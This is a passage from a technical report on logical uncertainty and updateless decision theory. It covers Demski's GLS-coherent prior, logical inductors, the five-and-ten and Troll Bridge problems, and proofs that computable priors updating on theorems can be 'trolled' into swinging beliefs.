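The retraction therefore leaves part of the original argument intact. The agent can be sure that its future self will become certain of x after seeing a proof of x. By strong plan-endorsement, the present self must then be certain of x conditional on its future self having seen a proof. With premise 3, that would still give P(x | □x) = 1. But the argument can no longer establish that conditioning on □x should determine the agent's probabilities for everything else. Demski had adopted GLS-coherence partly to make that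 possible, and he concluded that he had overestimated the importance of the Bayesian update. He admitted that GLS-coherence solves the two-update problem but loses almost every other good property people wanted from an update on proofs.

Strong plan-endorsement is close to Reflection, a condition that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in *Belief and the Will* (1984). (The reflection axiom □x → x is a different principle.) Van Fraassen's version deals with one statement at a time. If you learn that your later probability for a statement will be p, your present probability for it should be p. In the example, learning that the later probability for y will be 0.9 should raise the present probability for y from 0.55 to 0.9.

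Neither condition is reasonable without restrictions. Someone who expects to be drunk tonight and to feel sure then that they are fit to drive should not become sure of it now. Likewise, an agent should not defer to a future self that will rely on a faulty theorem prover. Plan-endorsement is reasonable only when the agent has good reason to think its future self will reason well.

### Logical inductors and their later selves

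Garrabrant and colleagues' *Logical Induction* (2016) shows that an agent can have a form of this self-trust without conditioning on proofs. A logical inductor assigns probabilities by running an imaginary market. Each sentence has a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and the ticket's price is the sentence's probability. The traders are polynomial-time programs that buy or sell according to the prices so far. A theorem prover adds new theorems every day. The market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

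To meet the criterion, the algorithm combines more and more traders, limits what each can lose, and sets each day's prices so that the combination has essentially nothing to gain from trading. When a proof arrives, traders who predicted it gain influence over later prices, and those who bet against it lose influence. This is how prices come to reflect patterns that nobody has proved. If a certain kind of statement has turned out true 90% of the time, for instance, traders who notice can profit until similar statements are priced accordingly.

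The market also avoids both weaknesses of the logical Dutch book argument. It values each trader's holdings without waiting for a proof, using every assignment of truth values that is consistent, by propositional logic, with the theorems so far. One ticket on x and one on ¬x are together worth exactly $1 in every such assignment, even if x is undecidable. If their prices added up to 60 cents day after day, a trader could keep buying both and gain 40 cents each time, so the two prices must approach a total of $1. The traders have no special access to mathematics, since each is limited to strategies that a program can carry out efficiently.

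The self-trust theorem applies to any sequence of sentences that a program can generate efficiently, one for each day. Let P_n be the prices on day n, let m be a later day, and let y be the sentence for day n. Roughly,

P_n(y | P_m(y) > p) ≥ p,

with an error that vanishes as n grows. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "greater than p" by one that changes gradually near p, because a market can contain sentences that refer to its own prices and flip at the threshold. A companion theorem has today's price approach today's expectation of the later price. The 0.55 in the example is such an expectation, halfway between 0.9 and 0.2.

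These theorems hold only in the limit, so they don't guarantee that the inductor trusts its later self about any particular sentence on any particular day. But they show that self-trust does not depend on conditioning. The market's reaction to a proof includes all the trading that follows, which today's market cannot compute in advance. Garrabrant and colleagues show that conditioning the prices on a growing list of sentences yields another logical inductor, but trading also keeps changing the underlying prices.

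When Demski gave up premise 2, he suggested that the original problem might be easier than he had thought, because the agent does not need Bayes-endorsement. An updateless agent might need only a very simple prior, with almost no structure and no built-in logic, as long as the prior strongly plan-endorses a very good method of updating on proofs, which would do the mathematical reasoning.

Building such an agent from logical inductors has proved difficult. *a failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design with two parts, one that produces logical facts and one that chooses a policy for responding to them. The probabilities come from a universal inductor, a kind of logical inductor that starts without the axioms of any particular theory and can take them in by conditioning. According to the post, the design made the agent updateless about which theory it was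 in, but not about the results of computations. To pay in logical counterfactual mugging, an agent must be updateless about those results. If the inductor has run for long enough, it may already have determined the digit when the agent chooses its policy, and the agent then has no reason to pay.

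## Choosing actions with a GLS-coherent prior

When Demski introduced the GLS prior, he also sketched an updateless agent that uses it, without ever updating it, to compare policies.

### The decision rule

The sketch follows UDT 1.5, an algorithm that Slepnev and Christiano worked out at a MIRI workshop in 2013, with the GLS prior in place of the original one. The agent looks for the program p with the highest value of

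Σ u · P(U()=u | A()=p),

where the sum runs over all possible payoffs u.

- p is a program that represents a whole policy. It specifies what the agent will do for each observation and each output of its theorem prover.
- A() is the agent's own decision procedure, so "A()=p" is the sentence that this procedure outputs p.
- U() is a program that calculates how well things turn out in the agent's world. PA has to be able to describe it, so Demski assumes that its output is a natural number.
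- P is the GLS-coherent prior.

If the only possible payoffs are 0 and 10, and P(U()=10 | A()=p) = 0.7, then p scores 7.

Under this rule, the agent treats its choice of p as a piece of news and computes the payoff to expect given that news. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent that can work out its own choice gives every other option probability zero, so the conditional probability for those options is 0/0. The GLS prior initially avoids this problem because "A()=p" translates to a letter and therefore has positive probability for every p.

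"U()=u" is a letter too, and the prior contains no connection between programs and payoffs. It does not even rule out U() having two values at once. If μ is a random grammar, a longer numeral makes "U()=u" and its negation rarer in the same proportion. The probability of "U()=u" therefore does not shrink to zero as u grows, and the sum is infinite for every p. Demski says the calculation is computable, though infeasible, when the set of programs is finite, but the set of payoffs must be finite too.

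Someone must therefore condition P on the provability of a few theorems before the rule is useful. One would be that U() takes exactly one value from a short list. Others would specify how the payoff depends on what the chosen program does. Deciding which theorems to include is the old question of how much arithmetic an updateless agent's prior should contain.

### Holding a proof of x

If the designer has done this, the agent now has to plan for the proofs it may see. The planning argument relied on the assumption that seeing a proof of x amounts to learning □x.

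Let E be the sentence "my future self holds a proof of x". If E describes the run of a known program, PA proves E → □x, because any number that passes the check for being a proof of x is a proof of x. GLS does not prove E → □x, because E is a statement about the contents of some memory at some time, so it translates to a letter, and no axiom of GLS ties that letter to □x. Even "the number 17 codes a proof of x" translates to a letter. Inferring "some number codes a proof of x" from it requires quantifier logic, which the translation hides.

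GLS-coherence therefore puts no limit on P(E ∧ ¬□x). The table compares two priors for a bet that wins $10 if x is true and loses $12 if x is false. Both priors give probability 1/4 to each of the four combinations that GLS allows for x, □x and □¬x, so P(x) = 1/2 and P(□x) = 1/4. Both also set P(E) = 1/8. The first prior makes E independent of x and □x, while the second allows E only when □x is true.

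| Plan | Expected gain if E is independent of x and □x | Expected gain if E implies □x |
|---|---|---|
| Never bet | $0 | $0 |
| Always bet on x | −$1.00 | −$1.00 |
| Bet on x if the future self holds a proof of x | −$0.125 | $1.25 |
| Bet on x if PA proves x | $2.50 | $2.50 |

Both priors are GLS-coherent. Under the prior that makes E independent, the best plan the agent can carry out is never to bet. An updateless agent would adopt that plan and stick to it even after finding a proof of x. P(x | □x) is 1, as the naturalistic update requires, but the plan has to respond to E rather than □x, and P(x | E) is only 1/2. The plan in the bottom row looks better, but no program can follow it, since no program can decide which sentences are theorems.

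The GLS prior need not make E exactly independent of □x. But when x is an equation, GLS does not refute "E and ¬□x and ¬x", so the prior gives that combination positive probability, and P(x | E) is below 1.

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski called the step from observing a proof to observing □x "perhaps problematic", especially since the agent isn't supposed to make such inferences about quantifiers automatically. By June 2016 he regarded this step as an error in his case for GLS-coherence. His argument required a prior that becomes coherent with x on the supposition that the future self has a proof of x, but the prior he supplied becomes coherent with x on the supposition that □x.

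### The pipe from proofs to provability

One way to close the gap is to build the connection, which Demski calls a "pipe", into the decision theory. Each plan gets direct access to the agent's theorem prover, rather than having to find a proof somewhere in the imagined world, and the designer stipulates that a report of x from the prover counts as □x. The agent then uses P(x | □x) = 1 to score the plan "bet on x when the pipe reports x", which scores higher than never betting.

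However, only the agent's own prover has a pipe. If somebody else's computer prints a proof of x, the printout is one more fact about the world, like E, and GLS does not require P(□x | printout) to be high. The inequality P(x | printout) ≥ P(□x | printout) still holds, but it gives only a weak lower bound if the right-hand side is small. The agent therefore trusts its own prover by construction, but trusts any other only as far as the prior allows. The naturalistic update was meant to remove this unequal treatment, which also gave rise to the paradox of ignorance. Demski concluded that his updates had not really been naturalistic.

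If the agent knows a machine's program, a more even-handed repair is to condition on □(E → □x), no matter whose machine E describes. On learning E, the agent would then be certain of □x, and so of x. But it would have to do this separately for each x, because "everything this machine has a proof of is provable" is a quantified sentence and does not constrain its instances. PA also does not prove that a physical computer runs its program without faults, so the prior would have to assign some probability to that.

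Another possibility, which Miëtek Bak raised with Demski, is to use a logic of explicit proofs, in which "t is a proof of x" replaces □x and still implies x. This fits the agent's situation better, since the agent has a particular proof t. The agent would still need to infer "t is a proof of x" from "the memory contains t", but that takes only a finite check. Demski thought such a logic might be a good candidate for a variant of his updates, but he did not build a prior on it.

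He did not consider the objection fatal. A decision theory that uses GLS-coherence has to pay special attention to the pipe, and that may be acceptable. But if the agent needs a pipe anyway, the pipe could run from the proof straight to belief in x. The agent might then not need GLS-coherence at all, since it would no longer need the reflection axiom to turn □x into x.

A direct pipe still faces Demski's objection to Slepnev that an updateless agent would remove it unless the prior endorsed it in advance. Demski later proposed strong plan-endorsement as the form that endorsement should take.

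### The five-and-ten argument

An agent can avoid planning for proofs by conditioning on them before choosing. It then faces a different problem, for which the standard example is a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill when the agent cares only about money.

*Embedded Agency* describes an agent that searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the $5 my payoff is x, and if I take the $10 my payoff is y". If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

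Neither this version nor the related Troll Bridge problem involves a GLS-coherent agent, so applying them to one is this report's own addition.

Let c be the sentence "A()=10 → U()=0". A() now outputs the bill the agent takes, and U() pays out whatever that bill is worth. Suppose the agent has already conditioned on the provability of "A()=5 → U()=5" and of the fact that the payoffs 0, 5 and 10 exclude each other. It searches for a PA proof of c. If it finds one, it conditions on □c. Then it takes the bill with the higher expected payoff. PA can work out what happens if the search succeeds:

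1. The agent conditions on □c, and the reflection axiom □c → c makes it certain of c.
2. Hence P(U()=0 | A()=10) = 1, and the expected payoff of the $10 bill is 0.
3. The expected payoff of the $5 bill is 5, so the agent takes the $5.
4. "A()=10" is therefore false. A conditional with a false first half is true, so c is true.

So PA proves that if c is provable, then c is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves c. When the search reaches this proof, the agent takes the $5, certain that its payoff is 0 if it takes the $10.

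The agent's mistake is to use P(U()=0 | A()=10) as a forecast of what would happen if it took the $10. It has followed the rules of GLS and probability, and every theorem it has conditioned on, including c, is true. *Spurious Counterfactuals* uses its title as the name for evaluations like this one, which are too low and are provable only because they are self-fulfilling. More reflection does not correct the error, because the agent's choice keeps c true.

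The first step uses the reflection axiom. An agent that respected only GL might be safe from spurious proofs, but only because it would learn nothing from proofs in general. An agent that conditions on c itself is no better off than the GLS-coherent one, because the difficulty arises with any update that makes the agent certain of what it has seen proved.

### When the argument applies

**The proof has to fit within the agent's search limit.** Löb's theorem is about proofs of any length, but the agent reacts only to proofs within its limit, so the argument needs a version of the theorem for bounded searches. According to a reply under *Troll Bridge*, which refers to a paper by Critch for the details, a bounded prover can still establish Löb's theorem about itself, given some further assumptions. The proof doesn't have to be long. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length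 and Logical Counterfactuals* has a similar agent that considers only proofs of length up to n. The length of the misleading argument grows in proportion to log n, so it fits more easily as the limit rises.

**The agent has to know the payoff of the alternative.** PA must prove that the agent values the $5 bill at more than 0. Here, a proof of "A()=5 → U()=5" guarantees this.

**A()=10 has to keep a positive probability.** This condition is the most likely to fail. "A()=10 → U()=10" is also a theorem, and is much easier to prove than c. If an agent conditions on both, taking the $10 bill implies two incompatible payoffs, so P(A()=10) drops to zero and the expected payoff of taking it is 0/0. The agent described above avoids this because it searches only for c, but an ordinary theorem prover would eventually prove both sentences. Once it has proved c, it also has a short proof of "A()≠10".

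The order of the search then matters. *Embedded Agency* considers an agent that checks short proofs first and acts on whatever payoffs it finds. In the simple universe it takes the $10, because the true payoffs have very short proofs. But if we replace the universe with a more complicated one that provably pays the same, the proofs of the true payoffs get longer while the length of the spurious proof barely changes, so the agent finds the spurious proof first.

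The designer also has to say what the agent does when an action has probability zero. If the agent excludes that action, a proof of "A()≠10" can be self-fulfilling, just as c was.

The usual remedy is the chicken rule, under which the agent takes any action it is certain it will not take. Since PA's theorems are true, the agent can then never find a PA proof of "A()≠10", because it would respond by making the sentence false. The rule also deals with c, provided the agent has already conditioned on the true payoff. If it found a proof of c, it would become certain of not taking the $10, and so would take it and get $10. That would make c false, so the search cannot find a proof of c.

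An agent can also avoid 0/0 by keeping a little uncertainty about its own hardware, but this doesn't make the resulting estimates reasonable. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, since a damaged agent does badly at most things. If that is why it goes left, its reasoning is flawed.

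### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule has a counterexample, which Demski's *Troll Bridge* credits to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up is worth −10, and not crossing is worth 0.

In the purely logical version, the agent takes the action with the best payoff that PA proves, and the troll blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses anyway. It crosses only when PA has also proved a better payoff for crossing. So PA proves two different payoffs for an action the agent takes, which makes PA inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. This argument can be formalized in PA, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent does not cross.

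A GLS-coherent agent crosses safely. The troll checks whether □⊥ is true, which is one of the few arithmetic facts that GLS settles. GLS proves ¬□⊥, which is true because PA is consistent. Once the agent has conditioned on the provability of the payoff rules, its certainty of ¬□⊥ makes the expected payoff of crossing 10. It also needs the chicken rule, so that no proof convinces it beforehand that it will stay. Its crossing can't be used within PA as evidence against PA, because the agent crosses on the basis of ¬□⊥, which PA does not prove.

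But Demski means the troll to suit the agent. In his version for probabilistic agents, the agent follows these rules:

- If P(cross) = 0, cross.
- If P(not cross) = 0, do not cross.
- Otherwise take the action with the higher expected payoff, and stay if they are equal.

Let P be the agent's probabilities after it has conditioned on every proof it has found, including one that staying is worth 0. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent's reason for crossing is that P(cross) = 0. Let d be the statement "if the agent crosses, its payoff is −10", and suppose the agent has found a proof of d, so by reflection it is certain of d. If P(cross) > 0, the expected payoff of crossing is −10, so the agent stays. It can cross only by the rule for P(cross) = 0, and in that case the bridge blows up. Either way d is true, so by Löb's theorem PA proves d, and the agent refuses to cross once it finds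 the proof.

This argument works for a GLS-coherent agent as it does for Demski's. The troll now asks about the agent's own calculation instead of □⊥, and GLS treats "P(cross) = 0" as just a sentence letter. The earlier qualification about bounded searches still applies.

A commenter on the post pointed out a possible gap in the original proof. The proof applies Löb's theorem while assuming that the agent crosses, and this is not valid in general. Applying the theorem to the whole conditional d, without assuming anything, avoids the problem.

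Demski points out that the agent would still give up a likely gain of 10 if being blown up meant a loss of 0.000001 instead of 10, because it is certain of the bad outcome and never weighs it against the good one. Reasoning with probabilities does not help at the bridge, because the agent gives up its uncertainty as soon as it sees the proof. It does help with a related problem. As Demski and colleagues note, Stuart Armstrong observed that the obstacle Löb's theorem creates for agents that must prove things about their successors does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically.

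According to *Troll Bridge*, the argument applies to any agent that respects the proofs it sees and eventually sees this one, so the problem is not specific to GLS-coherence. The post makes the same claim, without giving the proof, about an agent that uses logical induction and occasionally crosses at random to learn what happens. In this version, the troll also punishes the random crossings. The agent may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, and then find the proof of d and never cross again.

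### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Several commenters defended the agent. An agent that acts only on proofs cannot know that its logic is consistent, so it is arguably right to stay off a bridge whose safety depends on that consistency. Demski accepts this defense for the purely logical version but not for the probabilistic one, where the agent could have taken a calculated risk.

He compares this to a chess player who could sacrifice the queen and force mate in four moves. The player rejects the move, reasoning that only bad players give up their queens and that a bad player would bungle the mate. Distrusting queen sacrifices would be a reasonable rule of thumb, but the player is wrong to suppose that making this one would make them play worse for the rest of the game.

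*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture* locates the error in a step that the logical troll argument also uses. That step infers from the agent's action what its proof search must have found. The inference is logically valid but runs backwards from effect to cause. In a Bayesian network (a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached), one first cuts the links from an action to its causes and then works out what follows from the action. No good logical counterpart to this cut was known. A GLS-coherent prior does not provide one, since it contains letters and facts about provability but does not record which of them causally depend on which others.

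*A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals*, one of the later attempts to supply the missing piece, relies on ignoring the difference between reliably making a choice and committing to it in advance. A commenter agrees that this handles the five-and-ten problem, but adds that it is essentially the cut from Bayesian networks, which makes it close to causal decision theory. It might therefore fail on other problems that proof-based updateless agents were designed for, such as the absent-minded driver problem, in which a driver can't tell which of two identical turnings he has reached.

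Neither argument applies to Demski's updateless rule as it stands, because the rule scores programs before any proof search begins, and GLS proves neither c nor d. This advantage is limited, because the rule can tell good programs from bad ones only through the theorems its designer has put into the prior, and c and d are themselves theorems about payoffs. The designer would have to include enough such theorems to make the scores meaningful while leaving out the spurious ones, and neither GLS nor PA provides a way to tell them apart.

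## How true theorems can push beliefs up or down at will

Learning that a statement has an unexpected consequence is often a reason to doubt it. Under the axiom of choice, it is possible to pick one member from each set in any collection of non-empty sets. This sounds harmless, but Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used it to prove that a solid ball can be divided into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls, each as large as the original. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* cites this as a real-life case of a proof lowering belief in an axiom. The proof does not contradict the axiom, but it rules out the possibility that the axiom is true and a ball cannot be doubled this way. Anyone who had given that possibility some probability has to take that probability away from the axiom.

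A GLS-coherent agent reacts in much the same way. If it thinks x might be true and y false, a proof that x implies y rules out that case but leaves every case where x is false, so x tends to lose probability. The agent lowers its probability for x even if y is a theorem it has not yet learned, in which case "x implies y" holds whatever x is and carries no information about x.

Demski proved that computable GLS-coherent priors can be manipulated by a "troll", someone who chooses which theorems the prior is updated on. By picking the right theorems, a troll can push the probabilities of many sentences as close to 0 or 1 as they like, without using anything false. The coin-flip prior from the two-update problem had this weakness in an extreme form, since each implication from x to a fresh sentence halved the odds of x.

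### The theorem

A probability assignment is weakly non-dogmatic if it gives no theorem of PA probability zero. Without this property, an agent might have to condition on something it considers impossible. The GLS prior is weakly non-dogmatic.

Let P be computable, GLS-coherent and weakly non-dogmatic, and let x be any sentence with 0 < P(◊x) < 1. Then PA has a theorem t such that

P(◊x | □t) / P(□¬x | □t) ≤ 1/2 × P(◊x) / P(□¬x).

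Here □¬x is the same as "not ◊x", so the two fractions are the odds of ◊x after and before the update. Conditioning on the provability of t at least halves the odds that PA does not refute x. The theorem uses ◊x instead of x because the proof is easier and because P(x) ≤ P(◊x), so P(x) cannot stay high as P(◊x) falls.

The troll uses a theorem of the form x → y, where y is itself a theorem. To see what it does to the odds, consider the two possibilities separately:

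- If PA refutes x, then it proves that x implies anything at all. So □¬x implies □(x → y), and conditioning on □(x → y) removes none of the probability of □¬x.
- If PA does not refute x, it may or may not prove x → y. Conditioning keeps only the part of ◊x where it does.

The update therefore multiplies the odds of ◊x by exactly

P(□(x → y) | ◊x).

What remains is to show that for some theorem y this factor is at most 1/2.

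### A gap in the published proof

Demski's proof bounds the factor above by P(◊y | ◊x), because if PA proves x → y and does not refute x, it does not refute y either. He then claims, as a lemma, that some theorem y has P(◊y | ◊x) ≤ 1/2.

The argument for the lemma relies on the fact that no program separates theorems from refutable sentences. If every theorem scored above 1/2 and every refutable sentence scored at most 1/2, the score would separate them. So either some theorem scores at most 1/2, as the lemma requires, or some refutable sentence c scores above 1/2. In the second case P(□¬c | ◊x) is below 1/2, and the post concludes that P(◊¬c | ◊x) is too, which would make ¬c the theorem we want. But this reverses an inequality. GLS proves that □¬c implies ◊¬c, since PA does not refute what it proves. Hence

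P(□¬c | ◊x) ≤ P(◊¬c | ◊x),

and a small value on the left says nothing about the value on the right.

The lemma is also false as stated. We can construct worlds in which PA proves nothing beyond what GL forces, so that □z is true exactly when GL proves z, and fair coin flips decide whether each letter is true. These worlds obey GLS. GL's axioms and rules remain correct if we read □ as "GL proves", so every theorem of GL is true there. If □A is true there, A is a theorem of GL and therefore true, so reflection holds as well.

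Suppose an agent gives these minimal worlds a total probability of 0.9 and distributes the other 0.1 as the GLS prior does. Its probabilities are computable because GL is decidable, GLS-coherent because both parts are, and weakly non-dogmatic because of the 0.1 given to the GLS prior. If GL does not refute x, then ◊x is true in every minimal world. ◊y is also true in every minimal world for each theorem y of PA, because GL never refutes a theorem of PA. So P(◊y | ◊x) is at least 0.9 for every theorem y, and is never near 1/2.

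This agent is still easy to troll. Unless GL proves x → y, □(x → y) is false in all the minimal worlds, so the factor that matters is at most 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A single theorem makes the agent discard the worlds it considered most likely. The counterexample only shows that P(◊y | ◊x) is the wrong quantity to bound.

### A repaired proof

This report's own repair applies the separation argument directly to the factor f(y) = P(□(x → y) | ◊x). The new lemma is that for every ε > 0, PA has a theorem y with f(y) ≤ 1/2 + ε.

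1. If PA proves both x → y and x → ¬y, it refutes x. Given ◊x, then, □(x → y) and □(x → ¬y) exclude each other, and f(y) + f(¬y) ≤ 1.
2. Suppose the lemma fails for some ε, so that f(y) > 1/2 + ε for every theorem y.
3. If c is refutable, ¬c is a theorem, so f(¬c) > 1/2 + ε. By step 1, f(c) < 1/2 − ε.
4. A program can compute f(z) to within ε and output "yes" if the result is above 1/2 and "no" otherwise. It always halts, accepts every theorem and rejects every refutable sentence, which no program can do.

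The lemma needs ε because a program that only approximates f cannot always determine whether f is above or below 1/2. We can remove ε from the theorem by using two updates. The lemma with ε = 0.2 gives a theorem y₁ with f(y₁) ≤ 0.7. After conditioning on □(x → y₁), the agent's probabilities are still computable, GLS-coherent and weakly non-dogmatic. Unless the probability of ◊x has already dropped to zero, the lemma applies again and gives a second theorem y₂, for which the update multiplies the odds by at most 0.7. Together the two updates multiply the odds by at most 0.49. PA proves x → (y₁ ∧ y₂) exactly when it proves both x → y₁ and x → y₂, so conditioning on □(x → (y₁ ∧ y₂)) has the same effect as the two updates.

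So Demski's theorem is true in its original form, and a single theorem can cut the odds by a factor of a thousand or a million if its second half contains enough theorems. A troll can find such a theorem by going through the theorems of PA, calculating the factor for each to within a small error, and stopping at the first whose factor is clearly small enough. The search always ends, though with the GLS prior each calculation would take far too long to be practical.

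### Down, up and back again

Because the agent meets the theorem's conditions again after each update, the troll can repeat the trick. This gives the first corollary, which states that if 0 < P(◊x) < 1, the troll can drive P(x) as low as it likes.

To drive P(x) up, the troll applies the same method to ¬x, using theorems of the form ¬x → y. PA fails to refute ¬x exactly when it fails to prove x, so halving the odds of ◊¬x doubles the odds of □x. Since P(x) ≥ P(□x), repeating this pushes P(x) arbitrarily close to 1. The second corollary is that the troll can do this whenever 0 < P(□x) < 1.

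The pushes strengthen the agent's beliefs about proofs as well as about x. The agent becomes nearly certain that PA refutes x after enough downward pushes, or that PA proves x after enough upward ones. Both of these beliefs about proofs are wrong if x is undecidable.

Some undecidable sentences are safe from the troll. For example, the agent becomes permanently certain of Gödel's sentence g once it learns that PA proves g ↔ ¬□g. To make beliefs swing forever, the troll needs a sentence x for which □x and □¬x both keep nonzero probability no matter which theorems the agent has seen.

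Such sentences exist. To see why, let a program take a sentence z and list the theorems of PA one after another. After each, it tests whether GLS, together with the provability of the theorems listed so far, refutes □z or □¬z. It outputs "no" if it finds a refutation of □z, and "yes" if it finds one of □¬z. If z is a theorem, □z is true, so the test never refutes it and the output can only be "yes". If z is refutable, the output can only be "no". So if the program halted on every sentence, it would separate theorems from refutable sentences. For some x, then, it runs forever. The GLS prior gives probability zero only to what GLS refutes, so an agent with this prior never loses either □x or □¬x. (For other priors, Demski's version of this step waits for a probability to reach exactly zero, which works only if a program can recognise when that has happened.)

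Given such an x, the troll pushes P(x) below 1/10, then above 9/10, then below 1/100, then above 99/100, and so on. Between pushes it can show the agent the next entry in a complete list of PA's theorems, so that the agent eventually sees every theorem and P(x) still never converges. Demski's construction does this to a growing collection of sentences. At stage n it takes the first n eligible sentences, halves the odds of each at least n times, and then doubles those odds at least n times.

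The order of the theorems matters because it determines which finite set the agent has seen at each moment. Conditioning on a given finite set gives the same result in any order, so two agents with the same prior that have seen the same theorems agree completely. The effect of an implication also disappears once the agent sees a proof of its second half. Since □y implies □(x → y), an agent that has learned □y has the same beliefs whether or not it saw x → y first. But the troll can always show new implications before the agent sees proofs of the second halves of the old ones.

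### Conditioning on the theorem itself

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* also gives a second proof, due primarily to Garrabrant, in which provability plays no part in the update. It shows that beliefs can be pushed up or down even without GLS or Demski's unusual choice to condition on □t instead of t. The prior only has to be computable, weakly non-dogmatic and coherent with propositional logic, and x can be any sentence with 0 < P(x) < 1.

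Let y again be a theorem that the agent does not recognise as one. Conditioning on x → y keeps all the probability of ¬x, but only the part of the probability of x where y is also true. This multiplies the odds of x by P(y | x).

If P(y | x) were clearly above 1/2 for every theorem y, it would be clearly below 1/2 for every refutable sentence, because P(y | x) + P(¬y | x) = 1. A program could then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. So the troll can find theorems that halve the odds of x, or come as close to halving them as it likes. To raise the odds, it takes a refutable sentence c and shows the agent c → x, which is equivalent to ¬x → ¬c and so is the same trick applied to ¬x.

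Garrabrant's version is shorter, and the only repair it needs is the same treatment of ε. Demski points out that it is also slightly more troubling, because it covers more sentences. In the GLS version, the troll cannot push the agent's belief in x down if the agent is already sure that PA does not refute x. Garrabrant's version requires only that the agent have some uncertainty about x itself.

Both proofs depend on a computable prior that updates on theorems by Bayesian conditioning, so GLS is not what makes the agent vulnerable. An agent that goes back to conditioning on x instead of □x is still vulnerable. Demski thought that the details of the update might still matter, and a later prior by Eisenstat avoids the result by changing what the agent thinks it is learning.

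### Selling a ticket for a dollar

Suppose the agent starts with even odds on ◊x. The table shows how quickly repeated halving lowers the most it would pay for a ticket worth $1,000 if x is true.

| Halvings | Odds of ◊x | P(x) is at most | The ticket is worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1:1 | 1/2 | $500 |
| 3 | 1:8 | 1/9 | $111.11 |
| 10 | 1:1,024 | 1/1,025 | $0.98 |
| 20 | 1:1,048,576 | 1/1,048,577 | less than a tenth of a cent |

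After ten halvings, the agent will sell the ticket for $1 and expect to make at least two cents. But if x is a theorem the agent hasn't yet seen proved, the troll can buy the ticket, show the agent a proof of x, and collect $1,000.

The swings matter for decidable sentences too, because the agent has to act before PA settles them. PA eventually settles every decidable sentence, and the agent's probability for it then moves to 0 or 1 and stays there, but until then it can be almost anything. So the GLS prior can't be defended on the grounds that the swings affect only undecidable sentences, which nobody needs to care about. The ticket from the beginning of the report costs $4 and pays $10 if a distant digit of π is 1. An agent that gives this probability 1/2, and is certain that PA can settle the digit, buys the ticket. If its odds are halved once, its probability falls to 1/3 and it declines.

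The troll can even make money without knowing whether x is true. If the troll can push P(x) both up and down, it buys the ticket for $1, pushes P(x) above 0.999, and sells the ticket back for $999.

### Why this is not a Dutch book

These trades look like a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a theorem that is supposed to protect coherent agents, which John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman proved independently in 1955. If an agent's betting odds obey the axioms of probability, no set of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. The encyclopedia adds that the result depends on what "sure loss" means. Someone who gives a necessary truth a probability below 1 can be made to take a bet against it that is certain to lose. But if a sure loss has to be foreseeable from what people currently know, an agent can be uncertain about a logical truth without being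 exposed to a sure loss.

On the first reading, every form of logical uncertainty is irrational, since anyone who gives an unproved theorem probability 1/2 will lose a bet against it. The second reading is therefore the relevant one here, and under it the troll's profit is not guaranteed, because the agent can see how the plan might fail.

Consider a single halving from even odds. The agent thinks that PA proves x → y with probability 3/4: 1/2 for the case where PA refutes x, plus half of the remaining 1/2. If PA proves x → y, P(◊x) falls to 1/3. If PA does not prove it, then PA does not refute x either, and P(◊x) rises to 1. The average is

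3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2,

which is where the agent started. In the agent's eyes, a bookmaker who is counting on a proof of x → y has a 1 in 4 chance of never finding one. For ten exact halvings in a row, the probability that PA proves all ten implications is 1/2 + 1/2,048, so the whole plan has about an even chance of failing.

The troll takes no such risk, because it already has the proofs. But a Dutch book argument normally requires an ignorant bookmaker, as Demski repeats in *Radical Probabilism*.

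This shows that the agent is not incoherent, but it still has a problem. The agent never learns that the good outcome, which balances the bad one in the calculation, has occurred, because PA never proves that any sentence is unprovable. Over a long run of such theorems, the agent receives only the evidence that lowers P(◊x).

*Radical Probabilism* also has a betting argument against changing one's mind endlessly. Suppose an agent's probability for x keeps swinging between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4, the agent gladly sells a bookmaker, for $50, a ticket that pays $100 if x is true. At 0.6, the agent regrets the sale and will return the $50 plus another $5 to get the ticket back. The bookmaker keeps the $5 and repeats the trade when the probability returns to 0.4. This time the bookmaker needs no mathematical knowledge, but it must know that the swings will continue, because if they stop it may be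 left with a worthless ticket.

The agent gives probability 1 to its beliefs about x eventually settling down, by Doob's martingale convergence theorem, a standard theorem on Bayesian updating. The troll can prove it wrong because the agent gives probability zero to the actual sequence of theorems. Demski mentions a related result that somebody once described to him as "all mathematicians go to Bayesian hell". It says that any computable distribution over mathematics must have unlimited log-loss, a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to what actually happened shrinks.

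### Uniform coherence out of reach

Demski had hoped that some GLS-coherent prior, if not the one he built, would be uniformly coherent. Garrabrant's definition in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* applies to a program that keeps publishing revised probabilities. Write L(z, n) for the probability it gives to the sentence z in its nth revision. L is uniformly coherent if it meets three conditions:

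- L(⊥, n) approaches 0.
- If a program lists sentences z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on, and PA proves that each implies the next, then L(zₙ, n) approaches a limit.
- In the listed triples described earlier, where PA proves that exactly one sentence is true, the three probabilities approach a total of 1.

As an example of the second condition, let zₙ be "some even number from 4 to n is not the sum of two primes". Each of these sentences implies the next, so their probabilities must converge, even though L assigns a probability to a different sentence in each revision. A list that repeats one sentence forever also qualifies, because every sentence implies itself. The second condition therefore forces the probability of every sentence to converge. Garrabrant adds that the limits form an assignment coherent with PA.

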